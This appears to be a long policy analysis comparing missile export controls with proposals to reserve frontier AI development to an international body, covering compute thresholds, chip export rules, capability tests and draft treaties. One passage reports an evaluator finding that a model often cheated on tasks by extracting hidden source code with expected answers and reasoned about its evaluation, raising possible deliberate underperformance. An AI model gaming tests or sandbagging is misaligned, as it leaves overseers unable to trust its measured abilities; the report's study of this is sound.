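Delay is a fair standard, but it can excuse almost any failure unless someone says in advance how long the delay should be. An American intelligence estimate came close to doing so in November 1995, when it predicted that no country other than the major nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous United States within 15 years. The prediction rested partly on the assumption that the MTCR would remain a substantial barrier. Congressional auditors objected that the estimate presented assumptions as facts, and a review panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, thought it relied too heavily on a voluntary regime. The forecast held, but North Korea's poverty and failed tests may explain that just as well as export controls do.

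A delay is also worth more if governments use it. In Argentina and South Africa it lasted long enough for politics to change. Karp adds that slower programmes elsewhere gave neighbouring countries time to adjust. But the more complete regime that Smith described was never created, and the existing one has become harder to run. SIPRI (2022) reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, another MTCR partner, made consensus even more difficult. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, argues that the MTCR is ill-suited to an era of great-power rivalry, whereas the great powers may still share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

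The United States ran out of time to negotiate a missile agreement with North Korea. In 2000, according to Graham and Mistry, it offered to arrange two to four satellite launches a year if North Korea renounced long-range rockets. The talks stalled in 2001, and North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017.

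## Choosing the measure that would define reserved AI

The 500 kg and 300 km threshold lets an engineer classify a missile from its masses, fuel and engine without knowing who is buying it. An agreement on reserved AI, meaning AI development permitted only to one international body, would need a similar measure. The candidates are training compute (the total arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), measured capability and intended use.

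| Measure | What an official needs | Available before training? | How a developer could stay outside the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Model size and amount of data, or records of chip use | Yes, from the training plan | Reach the same ability with less training |
| Measured capability | Test results from the finished model | No | Run the tests with poor supporting software |
| Intended use | The developer's plans, and intelligence about them | Partly | Call the model general-purpose |

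Intended use is the weakest candidate. A missile buyer who means to use nerve agent will eventually order a warhead that sprays liquid, but a general-purpose AI model has no separate part that reveals its intended use. The same model can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief, and its developer may not know how each customer will use it.

### Counting operations

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

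operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.5 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations. The developer chooses both figures before training starts, and an inspector can check the total against the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would need about a month for this training run.

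The European Union's AI Act uses such a number. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and applies its heavier duties only to developers that also meet a revenue test.

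The MTCR has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal, because a missile that meets both thresholds is in Category I however harmless it is. The EU can use a looser test because a mistaken classification means tests and paperwork for a company, whereas under an agreement on reserved AI it would stop the project.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). This year's amendments to the Act mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements alone, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendments to practical problems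 such as missing technical standards.

The 10^25 figure seems to have survived too, although few people defend it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission could revise the figure on its own authority and that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to an update.

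An update would not necessarily raise the figure. The threshold has to rise as computing gets cheaper if the aim is to regulate only the few largest projects, but it has to fall as developers learn to do more with less computation if the aim is to cover every model with some fixed, dangerous ability. The MTCR's founders had a fixed danger in mind, based on the weight of a new nuclear state's first bomb. The parties to an agreement on reserved AI would have to settle its aim before anyone could say whether its number was out of date.

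### The smaller run that produced the better model

A compute threshold can reserve a weaker model while leaving a stronger one open to anybody. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks such as coding and search, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less compute to train. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have reserved only GPT-4.5.

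Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to a change in method. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then refine its behaviour (post-training). Until about September 2024, most spent roughly a hundred times more on pre-training than on post-training. New techniques for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by cutting pre-training to $20 million, which reduces the total by a factor of about nine.

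Epoch AI calls the saving a rough estimate from limited data, and its size depends on the test. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it learned to scale up the new methods. Even so, a lasting agreement has to work in the years when the trend does not hold.

The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI counted only the final run. It estimated OpenAI's total spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Counting experiments would give a fuller total, but one experiment may improve several later models, and there is no obvious rule for dividing its computation among them.

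Training data raises a similar problem. If a smaller model learns from text that a large model wrote, the large model's training arguably contributed to the smaller one. The preamble to the EU law counts the computation used to generate such synthetic data, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, but includes only computation before deployment. The MTCR's partners had the same trouble deciding what to count as payload, and eventually wrote a separate list of countable parts for each kind of vehicle.

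### An exchange rate that moves

Physics fixes the rate at which a given missile can trade payload for range, so the rate is the same today as in 1987. AI developers can replace training compute with several other things, and the rate at which they can do so changes as research advances.

Better algorithms have the broadest effect. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take

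*C* ÷ *r*^*t*

after *t* years. Starting from a threshold of 10^26:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 3.1×10^24 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 4.1×10^23 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 1.3×10^22 | 1.3 years |

In two years, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with a run barely above the EU's threshold at the threefold rate, or well below it at the sixfold rate. The compute required under the two rates differs by a factor of four after two years and 32 after five.

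These rates are assumptions, and the true rate is very uncertain. It depends on the ability being tested, because a new method may greatly improve a model's mathematics but do little for its writing. Progress also comes in jumps. If Epoch AI is right about reasoning techniques, those techniques alone saved more compute than a year of steady progress at the sixfold rate would have. Some improvements may work only in very large models, in which case small developers would benefit less than the formula implies.

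*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who concludes from this uncertainty that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is persuasive against a threshold that a legislature sets once and leaves alone, but less so against one that an expert body revises every year. That body would still have to estimate the rate.

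A developer can also use more computation when the model runs, called inference compute, to let it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts, though the paper does not measure this. It also finds that the existing legal thresholds all count training compute and leave out inference compute.

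A rough calculation shows that developers who need few answers would gain most from using less computation in training and more on repeated attempts at each task. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so an answer of 5,000 tokens takes about 10^15 operations, and a thousand attempts take 10^18. Training with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 saves 9.9×10^25, which is enough for about 100 million tasks at a thousand attempts each. A company answering a billion requests a day this way would use up the saving within hours, but a group that needed only a few hundred difficult results, such as working attacks on software, would use very little of it. Repeated attempts help less where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

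*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include inference. That is sound in principle, but the developer does not control how much inference a later user will buy. A licensing official could at most assume a generous amount, just as MTCR officials assume full fuel tanks. However, inference has no natural maximum comparable to a tank's volume.

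Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is even harder to count. Suppose a company trains a small model with 5×10^24 operations on a trillion tokens written by a model with a trillion parameters. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2×10^24 operations. The total under the EU's method is 7×10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, even though the small model may have acquired much of what the large one learned in a far bigger training run.

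An agreement could borrow the MTCR's incorporation rule and put the small model in the same class as its teacher. Read literally, the rule would also reserve a modest translation program trained on a reserved model's output. Fine-tuning an existing model raises the same difficulty and takes even less compute, typically under 1% of that used for the original pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

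Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that any capability in the leading models was likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If the reserved class were defined by a fixed capability, member states would soon have to police models that run on a personal computer.

### How Nvidia built below the chip limits

Governments have already tried to limit AI computing with numerical thresholds, but on chips rather than models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Both matter because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

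Nvidia responded with chips that reached only one of the limits. Its A800 kept the processing performance of the restricted A100 but cut the interconnect speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar modification of the H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its account of the rules that this was legal. The American government came to believe that the new chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

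The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap about a year after the original rule. It dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and made "total processing performance" (TPP) the main test. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The A800 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the new limit of 4,800.

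The bureau added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, officials wanted to stop companies from buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be equally powerful. Officials also said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800, although both chips already exceed the TPP limit of 4,800.

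The density limit makes the 2023 rule harder to evade. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 escapes the rule only if its density is below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 2,300 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 719 mm². The A100 delivers more than twice the performance from 826 mm². A buyer could still build a powerful cluster from the weaker chips, but would need many more of them.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the limits on processing. It was far slower at arithmetic than an H100 but had very fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a model rather than training it). The limits therefore pushed the design towards inference just as inference was becoming a substitute for training.

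The rules have since loosened for chips and tightened for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. For direct exports to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That covers Nvidia's H200, a chip with more than three times the TPP of the A800. Exporters must meet several conditions:

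- a laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment
- exports to China and Macau do not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers
- American customers do not have to wait longer for their orders
- the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely

The government left the control list in place but removed the presumption of denial for part of it, as with American drones in 2020. Exports of these chips to China from third countries still face that presumption.

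Buyers had also found that they could use a chip without importing it. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports lawmakers' complaints that Chinese companies could rent American chips through data centres abroad. To address this, a rule released on 16 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres as one.

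The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

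Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed they would perform

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5×10^24 operations

in a year, or just under the EU's threshold. The bureau may not have intended the match, but the arithmetic shows how a limit on hardware can enforce a limit on training. A company could train for longer or use several unconnected sites. Spreading the work has become easier, because the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs less communication between machines, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes.

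Intended use matters in these rules mainly as a ground for exemption. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose advertisements or videos, and the 2023 rule exempted weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres. These exemptions spare many ordinary businesses, but they also make coverage depend partly on what a seller or tenant claims, which the MTCR carefully avoided for Category I.

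The United States took about a year to correct its first chip export limits, even though it was acting alone and dealing with one dominant supplier. The MTCR's partners discussed a speed threshold for drones for more than two years without agreeing. If every member of an AI agreement had to consent to changing a threshold, the agreement could easily fall a generation of chips behind.

### Testing what a model is "capable of"

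Measuring capability directly would avoid these trade-off problems. A model that could design a pathogen would be reserved whether its developer had used 10^24 operations or 10^27. The rule could follow the MTCR's "capable of" wording, so that an official would assess what the model could do if used to the full, however the developer described it.

Recent test results show how difficult it would be to choose a measure that defines reserved AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses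 long histories.

The settings also affected the score. Astra scored as little as 17.5% at low reasoning effort with the standard harness, but at least 96.7% at every effort level with the other one. The stronger result did not take more inference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

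A developer that wanted to keep a model out of a reserved class would have the opposite interest, and could insist on testing it with the plain harness, much as France and Britain calculated the Black Shaheen's range at sea level. The MTCR's partners could settle that dispute by standardising the flight profile, because engineers can calculate the altitude at which a cruise missile flies farthest. No calculation gives the best harness for an AI model, so testers can only report the best one they have tried.

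Someone may later build better software for running the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Opus 5, which had previously scored 30.16%, achieved that score with the company's software. The claim comes from a vendor promoting its own product, and the two tests may not have used the same games. If the claim is roughly right, a model that officials had cleared under a 50% limit would have crossed that limit with no further training.

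How a test is scored can matter as much as the software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
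|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest software work. It is less clearly right for a security test, because finding and exploiting a hidden weakness may be the ability that worries the regulator. METR also observed the model reasoning about how it was being evaluated, so a future model might deliberately perform badly. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A body policing reserved AI would therefore need its own right of access.

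A capability test is much better at showing that a model belongs in a class than at showing that it doesn't. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the capability, but one that fails may have been tested with the wrong software or too little inference. The M-11 dispute was simpler, because accurate figures for the missile's mass and thrust would have shown what it could and could not do.

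### Before the model exists

An engineer can estimate a missile's range from its design, before anyone builds it. An agreement about who may build certain AI would need a similar estimate before training, because by the time anyone can test the finished model, the developer has done what the agreement forbids and holds a model file that others could copy or steal.

Pre-training compute can help forecast benchmark scores to some extent. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow related the two using the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The scores this relationship predicted for GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, were close to its actual scores or slightly lower. This is one informal analysis of models that already existed, so it is much weaker evidence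 than a forecast published in advance.

GPT-4.5 had good average scores, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The trend in compute would not have shown this, because the difference probably came from the training methods.

Specific abilities can also improve abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, with the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game, but with the better harness Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

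A regulator could probably forecast, within a wide margin, how a larger version of a known model would perform on average, but it could not rule out in advance that the model would acquire a particular dangerous skill. Training compute has faults, but it is the only candidate measure that officials can know before training begins.

### Using more than one measure

An agreement could use compute to decide which projects need permission, and capability tests to catch dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. For example, it might reserve every training run above 10^26 operations. Developers planning runs between 10^25 and 10^26 would notify an inspectorate, which would test the model at intervals during training and stop the run if the model's capabilities passed an agreed danger threshold. The inspectorate could also review a model's classification when better software appeared.

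Exceeding any one of the measures would have to be enough to make an AI system reserved. Category I can require both payload and range because a missile needs enough of each to deliver a nuclear bomb. But developers can substitute training compute for inference compute and vice versa, so they could escape a rule that required large amounts of both by cutting either one. Nvidia used a similar gap in 2022, when it lowered its chips' interconnect speed but kept their processing power.

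European law already does this in part. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25, based on its size, training data, test results and number of users. But designation brings extra reporting duties, which few companies would oppose as strongly as a ban, and the Commission's discretion has not yet faced a serious legal challenge.

The lower compute line in the hypothetical agreement would need regular revision. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers could match the ability of a 10^26-operation training run with less than 10^25 operations after about 25 months, or after about 15 months if efficiency rose sixfold each year. An annual review would be prudent, and inspectors would have to lower the line even while companies pressed them to raise it.

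A lower threshold would cover more harmless work. Large models for weather or biology can use a lot of computation without being able to write code, and dozens of ordinary commercial models may pass 10^25. Exempting such models by type would bring back the disputes about purpose. Testing them all would take expert staff, and the tests may be out of date within months.

Complexity is also a drawback. One commenter on the 2022 US chip rule complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it and that smaller firms would either break it by accident or give up legitimate trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculation. A rule that combined compute, inference, distillation and test scores would be far harder to apply than one based on a chip's TPP, and each extra measure would give a determined developer something else to dispute.

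Developers would also want to know that the threshold will not change halfway through an expensive project. An agreement could apply the threshold in force on the day a training run begins. But a company could then start a long run just before each revision, so permission to continue under the old threshold would have to expire after a few months or cover only a stated number of operations.

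## Who may build reserved AI and who grants exceptions

The MTCR restrains exports but leaves its partners free to build whatever missiles they like. An agreement on reserved AI would require member governments to stop their own companies and laboratories from training certain models, even for domestic use.

Reserving frontier AI would require far more of the leading states than the MTCR did. The regime's seven founders gave up little existing trade in 1987, whereas the United States and China would give up the most advanced part of an industry they both lead. The restriction would also be harder to enforce. A missile sale involves a foreign buyer and a shipment, and the exporter has to apply for a licence. A company that trains a model in its own data centre ships nothing, so officials would have to find the project themselves.

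### A single laboratory

The simplest proposal is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, and its members would ban such training everywhere else.

The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A thousand H100 chips, each managing 4×10^14 operations a second, would reach it in

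10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4×10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

so the ban would affect many developers besides the largest. A footnote suggests using two lines. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and governments would prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default.

Governments would enforce the limit mainly by ordering cloud companies to block runs that exceed it. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track how much computing power their customers use. This tracking works less well for a company like Google or Meta, which owns its data centres and would be reporting on itself. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

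Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them safe before building anything stronger. The members would share the results, beginning with scientific advances such as new medical treatments. *Taking control* (2023) describes the MAGIC consortium as the world's only AGI project, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

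The MAGIC paper has no counterpart to paragraph 2 of the MTCR Guidelines. Its phrase "prohibited by default" suggests that exceptions are possible, but the paper gives nobody the job of granting them. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave out legislative detail and political feasibility.

### A halt run by two governments

A much fuller text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers best guesses.

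| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless the treaty's technical body authorises an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

The last row is there because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people using them but still possible to stop large modifications.

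An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general would coordinate inspections and keep the definitions up to date. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster just under the limit would be of little use for a forbidden training run.

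The MTCR has no penalties of its own, but the MIRI draft has severe ones. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can order an inspection, in which case the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and can call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state trying to build superintelligence, including states that never signed.

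Unlike MAGIC, the MIRI draft would at first let nobody build advanced AI. It lists a globally monitored development project only as one of the conditions that might eventually justify lifting the restrictions. The draft's rules are still useful for designing reserved AI, because giving any developer exclusive rights would require banning everyone else from building it.

### Newer proposals

*An international project to develop AGI*, a January 2026 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, proposes an international project with "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing AGI. His reasons include being able to slow development for a few months at critical moments and making it easier to protect the finished model from theft. He prefers a project governed by a coalition of democratic countries, whereas MIRI's draft depends on China as a founding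 member.

MacAskill would also reserve less. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he objects that earlier proposals, including his own, overlook the value of speeding up helpful kinds of AI. He would restrict the most dangerous abilities, above all the automation of AI research, and leave developers free to build other large systems. This would leave much harmless work unrestricted. But officials would have to decide what a large model was for, which would be hard because a model that writes good software for a bank can probably also write software for AI research.

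In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms control and environmental agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its restrictions would end because they had achieved their purpose. He recommends that limits on frontier AI begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing larger training runs.

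### The American rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, an American export rule, is the closest any government has come to a Category I for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule covered the weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

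According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. The rule imposed the same requirement on advanced chips and used country allocations of processing performance to determine who could receive them. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States, so a company could not always escape it by training abroad.

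The AI diffusion rule had several exemptions. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions new licence exceptions alongside the new controls, and Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule left out models whose weights are freely available to the public. A developer therefore needed a licence to send its model to one foreign company but not to publish it for everyone. The MTCR also exempts published information, but published weights are the model itself, whereas a published paper only describes a rocket.

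The rule never took practical effect for model weights. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* adds that the administration thought the rule harmed relations with other countries, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS planned a formal notice and a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the agency gave no timetable.

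Even if the rule had been in force, it would only have been an export control, like the MTCR. An American company could have trained a model of any size at home and sold access to it. The rule is a precedent for defining a class of models by training compute, but not for forbidding anyone to build them.

### What governments have agreed

As of December 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed to reserve any kind of AI development for an international body. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals on compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. It also found that they depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run stayed within the rules. MIRI's draft reduces this dependence by putting human inspectors in data centres, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that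 the political will does not exist.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 and now taking shape, has nearly the opposite aim. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), it would fill a gap by both opening membership to all states, whatever their political values, and putting development first. States that join to get more AI are unlikely to give the organisation the power to forbid it.

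### A presumption or a flat ban

Hausenloy and colleagues draw on precedents for MAGIC such as the Montreal Protocol and the wartime Manhattan Project. For export controls, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues cites COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither proposal is modelled on the MTCR, but an AI agreement would have to settle its own version of each part of the Category I rule.

An AI agreement could adopt the MTCR's presumption of denial or ban reserved training outright. The main argument for a ban is that a mistake would be harder to contain. A government that wrongly approves a sale of ten missiles has released only ten, whereas a wrongly approved training run produces a file that thieves or careless staff can copy any number of times. The government also can't withhold spare parts later, as a missile supplier sometimes can.

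The argument against a flat ban is that the compute limit is a rough measure of danger. Today's specialised models, such as those that predict the weather or read X-rays, mostly use far less than 10^24 FLOP, but a flat ban would stop a larger one however harmless it was. The MTCR could be rigid because few civilian projects need to carry half a tonne for 300 km. An AI ban would lose support if it stopped plainly harmless projects as they grew, so some exceptions seem necessary. They could be narrow. For example, an agreement might ban general-purpose models outright and apply a presumption of denial to specialised ones.

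Under the MIRI draft, if a developer breaks the training limits without permission, members "shall" assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. They do not have to prove what the developer intended. This copies a feature of Category I almost exactly, since an MTCR official does not have to prove what a buyer wants a large missile for.

### Who decides on an exception

If an AI agreement left exceptions to national discretion, as the MTCR does, a government that wanted a model would decide for itself whether it could have one. The agreement would hardly restrain that government, especially if it believed a rival was about to grant itself the same permission.

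In MIRI's draft, the director-general can authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities he or she considers safe. Any council member can veto an exception, so neither the United States nor China could approve its own project over the other's objection.

The two governments could still trade favours, each accepting the other's doubtful projects. Other members may complain to the council, but it acts only by consensus, so either government could block a finding against itself. Either could also refuse a surprise inspection on its own territory, because that needs consensus too. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services and on each side's fear of what the other would do if it found a violation.

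An exclusive laboratory such as MAGIC would create another conflict of interest if it ruled on applications, because it would be judging projects that competed with it for chips and scientists. It might refuse too many, or approve those from the states that fund it. A separate office that does not build models should decide, preferably without a vote for the applicant's own government.

Joint decisions limit each state's freedom to act alone. Finke ranks preserving national sovereignty second among the qualities that a rule for relaxing the limits needs, after accurate judgement of the risk and ahead of ease of verification. He reasons that a state's view of AI may change within months, and that a state with no acceptable way to act on the change is more likely to break the agreement.

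### Chips, factories and research

The MTCR's only absolute ban is on factories for Category I systems, and MIRI's draft is also stricter about the means of production than about the product.

| Transfer | Between members | To non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; every council member must agree | Presumption of denial |

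Scher and colleagues reason that a chip factory can produce new chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. They worry that a state might join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The same reasoning would apply equally well to missile factories. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no member accumulates a stockpile.

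These controls would have an advantage that the MTCR lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. Missile technology had no such bottleneck, and North Korea could sell what the MTCR's partners refused to sell. The advantage may shrink, since China is developing its own supply chain and controls would give it more reason to do so.

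The MIRI draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, because better training methods let a developer do more with fewer chips. Members would have to stop their citizens from publishing or teaching it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

The research ban goes much further than the MTCR, which exempts basic research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no alternative. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But tens of thousands of people attend the top AI conferences, and a new method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The ban looks like the hardest part of the draft to verify and the easiest for a government to abuse.

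### Changing the limit and leaving

MIRI's draft allows much faster changes than the MTCR, whose consensus rule delayed the American drone proposal for more than two years. When delay would be dangerous, the director-general can change a compute limit immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other states can comment at a review conference every three years, but only the council can amend the treaty.

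Having only two vetoes would make revision easier, but either council member could still block it. Suppose the director-general cuts the limit from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP because a new method has made training three times as efficient. If the United States objects, the old limit returns after a month and now permits models that the founders meant to forbid. It would be safer for the limit to fall every year by a factor that the technical body calculates, unless the council agreed to leave it unchanged. A government that wanted to protect its companies would then have to persuade the other member to keep the limit where it was.

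Finke has considered the opposite change, raising the limit once AI is safer. A council of experts could decide when to do this, but governments may not accept its judgement. Governments might care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or less about either than the experts do. He suggests that the council could instead rule on whether specific technical problems, agreed in advance, have been solved, as mathematicians do with prize problems. Companies with money at stake would then work hard to meet the literal terms of the test.

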